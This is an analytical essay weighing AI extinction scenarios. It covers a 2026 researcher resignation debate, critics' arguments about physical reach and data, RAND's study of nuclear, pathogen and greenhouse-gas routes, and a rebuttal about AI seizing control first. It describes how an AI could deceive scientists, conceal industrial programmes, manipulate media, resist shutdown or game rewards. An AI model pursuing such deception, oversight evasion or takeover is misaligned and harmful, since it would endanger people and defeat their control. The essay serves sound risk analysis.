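# Are AI doomsday scenarios credible when AI has little physical reach and imperfect data, and which safeguards would decide the outcome?

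## What doomsday scenarios claim and what their critics object

An AI doomsday scenario is one in which artificial intelligence causes human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of people's ability to steer their own future. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is about computers that greatly outdo people at nearly every kind of thinking. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, recounts this history and judges the danger real but remote.

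Critics answer that today's AI is software that runs in data centres, has no body, and has learned mostly from text and images that people happened to record. To kill every human being, it would need access to laboratories, power stations, weapons and supply chains, and would have to overcome opposition from a great many people. Defenders of the scenarios reply that robots, networks and willing helpers can supply whatever the software lacks. Who is right depends partly on what AI cannot do now, but much more on how long those limits will last and which barriers would still hold without them.

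### The dispute of September 2026

The argument reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. In posts on X, reprinted at length in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

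Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety work, agreed in public. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said nobody at Anthropic yet had a plan for making a superintelligence do what its makers intend. The figure is his own, though a summary above AFP's report in The Korea Times, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), wrongly attributed it to the company. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's number "not unreasonable" on British television. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball took Hinton's remark as a sign of how far the industry sets the terms of the debate.

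Critics objected just as quickly. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable so that they don't turn into religious ones. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who sits on the Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, said that very few AI people know anything about nuclear weapons. He thinks AI may amplify the risk of nuclear war, but that the material danger still lies in the weapons.

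The most pointed reply came from the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who addressed it to Anderson Cooper, the CNN presenter who had interviewed Coxon. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) grants for the sake of argument that machines want to take over, are superintelligent and cannot be unplugged. He objects that someone still has to explain how motive and intelligence would lead to the death of every human, and says he has never seen anyone in the doomsday camp do it well. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but he finds its account of the actual killing weak. Coxon has partly conceded the point, writing that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needed to work on it, according to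 the Associated Press report *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), published by ABC News.

Some critics also doubted the motives behind the warnings. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected that part of the messaging was marketing ahead of the two companies' stock market listings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher, thinks that science-fiction talk helps the laboratories recruit. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who shares the worry about AI, points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that the heads of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that many academics with no company ties share the concern. This is hard to explain if the warnings are insincere. But sincere people can still be wrong, and Marcus accuses them of misunderstanding how the world outside their laboratories works.

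### Three different endings

Talk of "doom" runs together outcomes that need different kinds of proof. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate them:

- Human extinction: all living members of *Homo sapiens* have disappeared.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse: humanity permanently loses the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, although people may remain alive.
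- Permanent disempowerment: humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, along with any realistic way of getting it back. People might live on in comfort.

Extinction is the hardest doomsday claim to prove because human populations are scattered and live in very different conditions, and some would adapt after almost any disaster. An argument for extinction therefore has to show much more than how a disaster would start. Sienicki and Sienicki lay out a chain in which a hazardous process has real effects in the world, the effects spread on a large scale, intervention fails, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and then preservation and recovery fail as well. Each link needs its own evidence. A demonstration that AI can write a dangerous computer program supports only the beginning of the chain.

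The best-known scenario shows how much an AI would have to do to kill everyone. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025, with Alexander among its authors. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes its darker ending. A superintelligent system called Consensus-1 covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Some people survive in bunkers and submarines, so the scenario adds drones to hunt them.

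Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, quotes the passage for its absurdity, but its order of events also matters. Before it attacks, Consensus-1 has acquired factories and drones and has spent a period delivering cures and prosperity to people who believe it is safe. The objection that software has no body therefore does not refute the story as written. The disputed step comes before the attack, when the system acquires the factories and drones.

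Disempowerment can also happen gradually, as people hand consequential decisions to AI systems and lose their ability to influence events, until they have no practical way to reverse the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki say that delegation alone is not disempowerment. A government that lets software run its tax office has lost nothing permanently if it can switch to other software or back to clerks.

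### How software is supposed to become dangerous

A model is a program that has learned patterns from data, and a chatbot is a model that answers in text. An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a program that runs code, or a robot. Agents matter to the dispute because they take actions, as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in the summer of 2026.

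Misalignment means that a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. The Brookings commentary gives the example of an agent trained to play a racing game. Its developers rewarded it for points, assuming that points meant winning, but it learned to drive in circles and collect points without ever finishing the race. The failure came from a mismatch between the reward and the developers' intention, not from malice or a wish to cheat.

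The worry about more capable agents concerns subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system adopts on the way to its main one. Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any task, so an agent with a badly specified goal may have reason to acquire them and to avoid being shut down. In Bostrom's extreme thought experiment, a superintelligence that makes paper clips uses everything within reach for that purpose. Pinker (2026) calls most doomsday scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, beginning with that one. His reason, according to ITHome's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a Chinese summary of the letter, is that such stories confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. The subgoal argument is meant to work without any such desire, so his objection partly fails. It is stronger if he means that nothing forces a capable system to pursue one goal regardless of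 the consequences.

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers for the project AI Impacts, has examined exactly that gap. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduces the worried position to three claims:

1. Superhuman AI systems are likely to be goal-directed.
2. Their goals are likely to be disastrous by human standards.
3. Such systems could take control of the future, either rapidly through superior technology and strategy, or gradually as they accumulate power and resources.

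She then asks how much goal-directedness the argument needs. A system that always does whatever best serves its goal would seek control of everything. But a system might instead behave "like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable", drawing up plans and forecasting sales without ever considering seizing the world's energy supply to sell more groceries. Buyers may well prefer such systems, since employers tend to prefer staff who predictably follow rules. Grace does not claim that these gaps refute the argument, but she says each claim depends on a matter of degree, such as how single-minded a system is or how far its values are from human ones, that abstract argument leaves open.

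The critics object mainly to the third claim, and their objection concerns physical integration and data quality. Physical integration is the degree to which AI systems are connected to machines, laboratories, infrastructure and weapons. Data quality is how accurate, varied and relevant the data are that a model learns from or acts on.

### Why intelligence might not bring power

Milton Mueller's article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, criticizes the idea of a machine that matches or exceeds people in every area. Its subtitle calls the idea an illusion that distorts the governance of digital technology. To answer doomsday scenarios in particular, critics need a narrower claim, that superior calculation does not by itself give a machine physical power because the machine still faces limits of energy, economics and physics.

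Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available on the internet. He argued that few people build them because laws, police and supply-chain controls stand in the way. If he is right, an AI that produced a better blueprint would not remove the main obstacle. Xing also compared assembling a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, since the sequence, temperature and surroundings all have to be right and one misplaced piece ruins the whole. If good designs easily became working organisms, he added, drug design would be easy too.

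Khlaaf makes a similar argument about nuclear facilities. They are air-gapped, meaning no network connects them to the public internet, and their engineers work to much stricter standards than those at ordinary software companies. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to be carried in on a USB drive.

Poor data compounds the problem of limited physical reach. Pinker argues that an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that knowledge of the world comes only through observation and experiment. The Brookings commentary cites Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, who held that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, and David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect real progress only from data that an agent generates by interacting with its surroundings. If that is so, the lack of data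 and the lack of physical reach are the same problem. When a plan depends on facts that nobody has recorded, such as how a new organism behaves in human lungs, somebody has to run experiments, which require equipment, materials, time and labor.

The appeal to physics is the weakest part of the critics' case. The laws of physics permit epidemics and hydrogen bombs, so they cannot by themselves rule out a catastrophe. The constraints that matter are practical: who has access to what, how long things take, and who is watching. Khlaaf's own example, Stuxnet, shows that an air gap stops an attacker who has only a network connection, but also that software can cross the gap when a person carries it. The chemical weapons controls that Xing cites keep attacks rare, which is a great achievement, but that doesn't show they would stop a capable and persistent attempt.

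The objection that AI lacks a body also applies mainly to an AI that acts on its own. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish that case from people who use AI to do harm, organisations that deploy it carelessly, and rivals who deploy it too fast. A terrorist with an AI assistant, for example, can carry out an attack without the AI needing a body. According to the Associated Press, many researchers see the danger in people, nations or groups that turn AI on their adversaries.

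### An AI that builds its own means

Soares thinks none of the limits will last. Guarding nuclear weapons does not reassure him because an AI would not need to seize them. He told CNN that it could start "from almost nothing" and build its own arsenal, or something more advanced. He and Yudkowsky expect this to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems with little or no human help. Beyond some point, they think, such a system would find strategies that no human has imagined. Soares mentions possible routes, including robots that build more robots and an automated laboratory that synthesises new organisms, but he treats the details as unimportant.

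One doomsday scenario starts with AI systems that have escaped human control, have any goal that more computers would serve, and do not care about people. Its proponents argue that these systems would by default reshape the world into something people cannot survive, even if they were not hostile.

A chess analogy shows what is right in this argument. A beginner playing a champion can safely predict defeat without being able to predict a single move, so it would be a mistake to demand the moves in advance. But the prediction is safe because both players start with the same pieces and champions have a long record of beating beginners. If the champion had only a king, the beginner would be the favourite. An AI that starts "from almost nothing" is in a rather similar position. Soares needs to explain how quickly better play makes up for missing pieces, and he is much more confident than anything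 he offers on that point justifies.

Alexander's reply to Pinker has a similar gap. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) makes a deliberately simple argument that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the series will pass human ability. Alexander says nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of that point. He supports this with evidence that mental abilities tend to rise together in people, in other animals and across generations of AI models. This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks intelligence is too vague a notion to increase. It is a much weaker answer to Pinker's remark about observation and experiment, because even a brilliant chemist can't get results without a laboratory.

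### People who hand over the means

There is another reply, and it requires no leap from nothing. People may connect AI to the physical world themselves, because it is useful.

Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, told CNN that scientists already discuss with AI systems which experiments to run. He finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking a scientist into building and releasing a pathogen. In Grace's gradual scenario, AI systems come to control the future without such a trick, because they are better than people at gaining power and resources. Larsen's hopeful scenario, *AI 2040*, includes a global agreement on AI and people settling in space. According to CNN, even that scenario ends with machines in charge at some unspecified point.

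This reply meets Xing and Khlaaf on their own ground. It agrees that power depends on access, and then says where the access will come from. It also makes the safeguards easier to name. In an autonomous case Sienicki and Sienicki look at six conditions: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. Physical reach falls under access, and access is largely something that people grant, monitor and withdraw. The two authors write the general worry as a gap,

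$$G(t) = C_{AI}(t) - C_{control}(t)$$

where $C_{AI}$ stands for what AI systems can bring about at time $t$, and $C_{control}$ for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, limit and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever the first grows faster than the second. They are frank that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap need not mean disaster, since the safeguards may have started with a comfortable margin. As a way of seeing the disagreement I think the formula earns its place: critics mostly talk about the present size of $C_{AI}$, and defenders about how fast it grows.

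The weak point of the gradual argument is its claim that disempowerment would be permanent. Societies depend on electricity and would suffer terribly without it, but that dependence doesn't give power stations control over them. Proponents need to show why people could no longer replace or overrule the AI systems they had come to rely on. The reason might be speed, secrecy, or competition between firms and states that are each afraid to stop first. These mechanisms are plausible, but they are claims about institutions, and rising benchmark scores are not evidence for them.

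### Can anyone prove the scenarios wrong?

Khlaaf's charge of unfalsifiability is valid for one part of the doomsday case, the claim that a superintelligence would find a method beyond human imagination. No list of blocked methods can count against this claim, because the fatal method is by definition missing from the list. Xing calls this "handwaving" and says it may be enough for a casual conversation or a debate, but that legislation needs a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

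The rest of the case is easier to test than the charge suggests. Researchers can check whether AI agents acquire resources without being asked to, whether they evade oversight, whether their help makes a novice more competent in a laboratory, and how much AI research they do unaided. Coxon has also given a date. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told the *Wall Street Journal* things could be out of control by the end of 2027 in the most aggressive scenarios. If nothing of the sort has happened by then, that will count against him.

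No one would be left to record an extinction, but engineers already deal with events that must never happen even once. They study the steps that lead to such events and test the barriers in between. Critics should meet the same standard. Their claim that existing controls would stop a catastrophe is empirical, and it deserves belief to the extent that those particular controls have withstood attempts to get past them. Lin may be right that programmers are seduced by the experience of making a machine come to life, but that doesn't affect whether a given barrier holds.

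### "Cannot now" and "could not later"

Proponents of doomsday scenarios and their critics hold similar views of present AI. Coxon told CNN that there is no risk of extinction "right now" and that the worst current models could do is hack into something and perhaps cause a lot of damage to infrastructure. Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said that he feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Among the critics, Marcus writes that machines are not superintelligent yet, "though presumably true eventually". Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, wants independent oversight and human control, and admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

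So listing what AI cannot do today refutes almost none of the doomsday arguments. Critics need to explain why the limits will last, or why safeguards will keep up as the limits disappear. Their record of predicting lasting limits is poor on purely mental tasks. Marcus pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not add one trophy to two trophies; according to Alexander, GPT-4 did it easily. In July 2025 the Brookings commentary found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time. It relied partly on a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's risk assessment still rated the danger of automated research leading to catastrophe as low, but the company said that it was less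 confident than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration".

AI may progress more slowly in the physical world than it has in mathematics and programming. Text is easy to copy and a program can practise on it millions of times, while work with factories, cell cultures and robots is slower and more expensive. CNN noted that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his announced dates for bringing the Optimus robot to consumers. Quick progress in mathematics and programming gives some reason to expect progress in robotics and biology, since both use software, but judging how much requires evidence from those two fields.

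### How far apart the numbers are

Defenders often state their view as a probability, and the probabilities differ widely. Soares thinks the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. Alexander has published figures between one in five and one in three, without saying by when. Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" covers a single decade.

Surveys of the wider field give lower but still worrying estimates. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) covered 2,778 researchers in October 2023, and their median estimate for an outcome as bad as extinction was about 5%. According to Alexander, more than half of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 follow-up survey, which was not published until September 2026, gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". He guesses that the figure would be higher now. He may be right, but differences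 in wording can change the answers to such questions, so the two results are weak evidence of a trend. The later question also combines two outcomes that Sienicki and Sienicki separate, so a researcher who fears that people will drift into irrelevance gives the same answer as one who fears a plague.

Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins (2026) repeats with approval in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. That is a little harsh, because someone who says 20% will support different laws from someone who says one in a million, and the numbers make this visible. But the figures are not based on past cases, because there are none, and few people who give them show how much each step of the chain contributes. Marcus and Soares could agree on every fact about current models and still differ wildly over the outcome, because they disagree about how readily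 intelligence gives control over the physical world and people.

Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a probability of extinction. They would rather researchers measure the intermediate steps, where an experiment or a failed safeguard can change someone's mind.

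## RAND's study of three ways AI could cause extinction

Marcus asks the doomsday camp to explain how every human would actually die, and sceptics have made the most systematic attempt to answer him. Michael Vermeer is a physical scientist at RAND, an American research organisation best known for its cold war work on preventing nuclear catastrophe. With an engineer and a mathematician, he tried to work out how an AI could wipe out the species. RAND published the result, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, in May 2025, and Vermeer retold it for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

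The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet. They concluded that nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, but they could not rule out that engineered disease would. They found that heating the planet could also cause extinction, although they could not say how an AI would do this. These results are more alarming than the relaxed tone of Vermeer's article suggests.

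### A hypothesis that one scenario could refute

Vermeer's team assumed that an AI would try to kill people and asked only whether it could succeed. Success meant the death of every human being, not just the collapse of society. They hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed.

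The team's assumption of a hostile machine is useful because it sets aside Grace's and Pinker's doubts about machine motives and leaves only the question of whether the machine would have the physical means to cause extinction.

A single convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios could prove it, because the next one might work. The word "conclusively" also means that the hypothesis could be true even if the danger were intolerable. An AI with a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone would not be a conclusive threat, yet no government would license a power station that carried the same risk.

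### Nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors

Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer, writing in Scientific American, supposes that an AI could somehow launch them all. The explosions could not reach everyone, because people live in too many places. Fallout would poison much farmland, but there are too few warheads to irradiate all of it. Nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail, would do damage much further away. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most fuel to burn, Vermeer writes, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

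The dinosaur comparison shows that nuclear winter would be milder than an event that destroyed many species, but a milder event might still destroy ours. Geography is a better argument against extinction, because food would have to run out everywhere, for so long that no group of a few thousand people survived.

A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* is more pessimistic. It assessed 17 threats to health and found "extinction potential" this century in only two, nuclear conflict and the misuse of AI, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The commission stresses that famine after a nuclear war would affect every region, including those far from the fighting. *The Lancet*'s editors add that both dangers remain unlikely. The commission disagrees with RAND less than it seems to, since it describes what could happen and Vermeer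 describes what probably would. But a famine can reach every region without killing everyone, so Vermeer is more convincing on whether nuclear war would cause extinction.

None of this makes it unlikely that an AI could start a nuclear war. The RAND team considered three ways it might happen, described in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government could build AI models into its nuclear decision-making. An AI could deceive the people involved in those decisions with propaganda about an adversary or falsified technical data. Or it could take control of the weapons without permission, most likely through computer networks. RAND concluded that strict launch safeguards make all this impossible "at present", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). That could change if governments give AI a part in the decisions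 or if an AI breaks into the systems.

### Pathogens and the people they would miss

A disease is a better candidate than a bomb for causing human extinction because it spreads by itself. Vermeer considers a pathogen that kills 99.99% of humanity, far worse than any plague on record. That would leave about 820,000 of today's 8.2 billion people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill 99.99995% of humanity to leave only about 4,000 survivors.

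The total number of survivors makes humanity's prospects look slightly better than they are, because recovery also depends on where the survivors are. If deaths were random, a town of 50,000 would have about five survivors, who might never find anyone else. But a city of ten million would have about a thousand, so the conclusion probably holds.

Lethality is in any case only half of the calculation, since a disease kills only the people it infects. If $N$ is the world's population, $a$ the share of people who catch the disease, and $f$ the share of those who die of it, then

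$$\text{survivors} = N\,(1 - a f)$$

If the disease kills everyone it infects ($f = 1$) but misses one person in a hundred ($a = 0.99$), about 82 million people survive because separation protects them from infection.

This is why isolated communities are the main obstacle in RAND's analysis. The team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world. But some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find and kill them by other means. The survey *Extinction of the human species* argues more generally that to cause extinction, a catastrophe has to eliminate virtually everyone across very different environments, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and unfold faster than people can learn about the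 threat and respond. The survey adds that some possible catastrophes are large enough to meet all three conditions.

In *AI 2027*, the AI uses drones to get around isolation. In RAND's scenario, people oversee and carry out the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times. A later section covers whether AI can supply the laboratory skill they would need. The RAND team said it could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, "but we cannot rule out the possibility", as quoted in The Sociable.

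### A few hundred megatons of gas

Vermeer does not think that ordinary climate change would cause human extinction, even if AI accelerated it, because people would move to wherever remained habitable, including the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. He estimates in Scientific American that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable for people.

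This scenario comes very close to refuting the team's hypothesis. In passages that The Sociable quotes, they call it "a true extinction threat" and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They stop short of rejecting the hypothesis because "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect".

The comparison with plastic shows that modern industry could clearly produce this quantity, but also that doing so would take a great many factories. An AI would have to direct them while international monitors and the workers either failed to notice or failed to act. The main obstacle is therefore keeping such a programme secret. Institutions can make that harder by checking what factories produce and what is in the air, without first settling any argument about superintelligence.

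### Four requirements

The team used the three scenarios to list what a hostile AI would need to cause extinction. Vermeer says the AI would fail if it lacked any one of these things.

1. **An objective of extinction.** Each scenario is so hard to carry out that nobody could do it by accident, and somebody would have to keep going after most of humanity was dead.
2. **Control of key physical systems.** A plan kills nobody until something launches the missiles, runs the chemical plants or releases the disease.
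3. **The ability to persuade people and to hide.** The AI would need human help, and it would have to conceal its actions for long enough that nobody stopped it.
4. **Survival without human support.** The people who run power stations and data centres would die with everyone else, and the AI would still have to deal with the remaining survivors.

The fourth requirement shows why killing most people is so different from killing everyone, since an AI that depends on human maintainers would weaken itself as it killed people. In the disease scenario, RAND thinks the infrastructure that AI depends on today "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. A later section discusses whether robots could keep it running.

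But the list isn't as strict as Vermeer claims. A gas that lasts for centuries keeps heating the planet by itself, so an AI that had released enough of it could still cause extinction after losing its own electricity. The Sociable lists the minimum capabilities in the report's greenhouse scenario: the objective of causing extinction, the ability to organise large-scale chemical manufacturing, and the ability to conceal it. It doesn't list the ability to survive without people.

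The first requirement also fits RAND's three methods better than it fits Bostrom's paper clip machine, which would only need to be indifferent to people to cause extinction. Vermeer is right that nobody could manufacture hundreds of megatons of exotic gas by mistake, but that doesn't rule out extinction caused by an indifferent machine.

The objective could also come from a person or group instead of the AI. The team concludes that extinction is implausible unless "an actor" intentionally seeks it, and a human actor could use an AI to get the other three.

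### Why the requirements should not simply be multiplied

Multiplying the probabilities of the four requirements gives the chance of meeting them all only if they are independent, meaning that meeting one does not make the others any more likely. Without independence, we can't conclude that meeting all four is next to impossible just because each is improbable.

Take an invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and not as estimates of the real risk. Suppose each of the four conditions has a 10% chance of coming about, independently of the rest. The chance of all four is then

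$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$$

or 0.01%, one in ten thousand.

Now suppose that the conditions share a cause. There is a 10% chance that someone builds a very capable AI, and if that happens each condition becomes 80% likely. The chance that the AI arrives and all four conditions come with it is

$$0.1 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.041$$

or about 4%, which is 400 times as high.

Each condition can have the same overall probability in both versions. If each has a 2.2% chance without the very capable AI, its overall chance is still about 10%, because $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.022 \approx 0.1$. An expert who assessed the conditions one at a time would estimate 10% for each of the four in either case, and could not tell from those numbers whether the danger was 0.01% or 4%.

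Adding conditions lowers the second result much less than the first. A fifth independent condition at 10% would make the first result ten times smaller. A fifth condition that also becomes 80% likely once the AI exists would lower the second result only from 4.1% to 3.3%. With ten conditions in total, the second result would still be about 1%, while the first would be one in ten billion. A critic who lists more things an AI would have to do therefore does little to lower the estimated risk unless at least one of them stays hard however capable the AI becomes.

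One such condition makes a big difference. If three of the four stay at 80%, but control of physical systems stays at 5% even for the very capable AI because the barriers around factories and weapons don't depend on outwitting it, the result falls to $0.1 \times 0.8^3 \times 0.05$, or about 0.26%. That is a sixteenth of what it was. A critic would have to add about twelve conditions at 80% to get the same reduction.

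How far RAND's four requirements depend on one another is a matter of judgement, but three of them are abilities that would probably grow together. An AI that could persuade people would find it easier to gain physical control, since people control access to physical systems, and an AI with enough physical control could build what it needed to survive alone. The fourth requirement, the objective of causing extinction, is more independent, because greater ability doesn't by itself give an AI that objective.

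An AI that needed people to repair its power stations would have a strong reason to keep them alive. On this view, getting rid of people would become practical only once the AI could do without them, so a long record of good behaviour before that point would be rather weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards.

### An AI that has already taken control

One month after the report appeared, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that RAND's team asked the wrong question, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and led the country of 9 million to surrender. The group argues that once an AI, or a team led by one, had gained control this way, it could cause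 extinction by any means and "over any timespan". A comment beneath the post adds that there would be "no hurry", because the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plan.

This is a very good answer to the survivor arithmetic. Isolated communities are an obstacle in RAND's scenario because the AI has to find and kill them while society collapses around it. An AI that already governed the world could search for them without time pressure. It could also keep human maintainers at work until it had machines to replace them, so it wouldn't need to be able to survive without people until the end. Some of RAND's strongest reasons for doubt therefore apply only to an AI that attacks before it has taken control.

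But Rotterdam is a poor guide to how an AI would come to rule. When the bombers arrived, a German army was already fighting inside the Netherlands, and Germany had the soldiers to occupy the country and a state to administer it. The small number of deaths reflects the attacker's strength on the ground. RAND's second requirement is that an AI have some equivalent, such as robots, human collaborators or police forces that take its orders. German rule also ended after five years, when armies came from outside. If an AI controlled the whole world, no outside army could end its rule, which makes permanent control more plausible, but the AI would first have to overcome every nuclear-armed state.

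The Observatory suggests how an AI might gain this power. It could manipulate social and traditional media until people no longer wanted to resist, or steal from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to hire people to do the work. The Observatory complains that RAND instead makes the disease scenario depend on "generally capable robots". This is only partly fair, because the requirements that The Sociable reproduces allow for either human assistance or capable robots. However, robots do become indispensable towards the end, when almost no one is left to hire.

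One commenter under *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objected that the Observatory was moving the goalposts, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to techniques that could kill everyone. That describes the study correctly, but it is a weaker defence of Vermeer's public claim that AI would find it "very hard" to get rid of us all, because he attached no such limit to that claim. Someone replied in the same thread that control makes mass killing much easier, citing historical genocides carried out with simple weapons.

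The Observatory has shown that extinction need not happen in a single attack, and that the difficulty of killing scattered survivors is weak evidence about what an AI could do once it had won. It has not shown that winning would be easy. RAND's definition of success also excludes permanent disempowerment without extinction.

### What three scenarios can show

The Observatory also objects that a future AI need not limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate. It says RAND tried to work out how something much smarter than its researchers would think. This objection applies to any scenario study, including those that end in doom. Analysts can examine only the scenarios they think of, and the failure of three doesn't mean a fourth would fail. Still, an appeal to methods that nobody has described is open to Khlaaf's charge of unfalsifiability.

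Scenario analysis is better at finding possibilities and bottlenecks. The greenhouse case identifies a physically possible way to cause extinction, which most arguments about superintelligence don't do. The disease case identifies isolation as a barrier that doesn't depend on knowing which pathogen will arrive. Comparing the cases also reveals needs common to all three attacks, such as secrecy, so a safeguard that exposes hidden preparations would help against more than one kind of attack.

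However, a scenario can't show how likely extinction is. Detail is misleading because each added event makes a story more vivid but less likely to happen exactly as told. Vermeer's team distrusted existing forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction by 2100 between zero and 10%, and reasonably offered none of their own. Their study therefore isn't evidence that the chance is low.

Assessing the scenarios separately can also understate the danger, as the RAND team recognised. In another passage quoted by The Sociable, they write that a capable adversary "might choose to employ multiple methods together", so no single method would have to kill everyone. They add that a population that survived the first disaster would be far more vulnerable to the next one, natural or otherwise. A few thousand people may be enough to revive the species in good conditions, but conditions after a nuclear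 war or a global plague would be about as bad as they have ever been. Estimates based on the number of people alive at the end of the attack therefore depend on the assumption that those survivors would recover.

The Observatory acknowledges that its account is also speculative and that calculations would do little to prove or disprove it. The dispute then depends on which scenarios people find plausible, an uncomfortable basis for policy. It is more useful to ask what anyone would observe if the requirements were closer to being met.

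### Warning signs and recommendations

Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. RAND's analysis points to several developments that would bring this nearer:

- AI models scheme against or deceive the people who test them. In Scientific American Vermeer says that developers have already observed the capacity for both.
- Governments bring AI models into decisions about nuclear weapons, or an AI gains unauthorised access to the systems that control them.
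- Generally capable robots become common. RAND has warned separately that millions of them may be "a software update away" from embodying hostile AI.
- Power stations and data centres begin to operate without human maintainers.
- Somebody produces large amounts of very potent greenhouse gases outside international monitoring.

Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the chemicals that could overheat the planet, and improving surveillance for pandemics. These measures would help whether the attacker was an AI, a government or a terrorist group, and pandemic surveillance would also help against natural diseases. He also favours investing in AI safety research, and thinks people who don't believe in the extinction risk should too, because the same practices reduce smaller, more certain harms. The Observatory calls RAND's approach "wait and see". That description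 doesn't fit arms reduction or chemical controls well, though none of these measures limits how capable AI may become.

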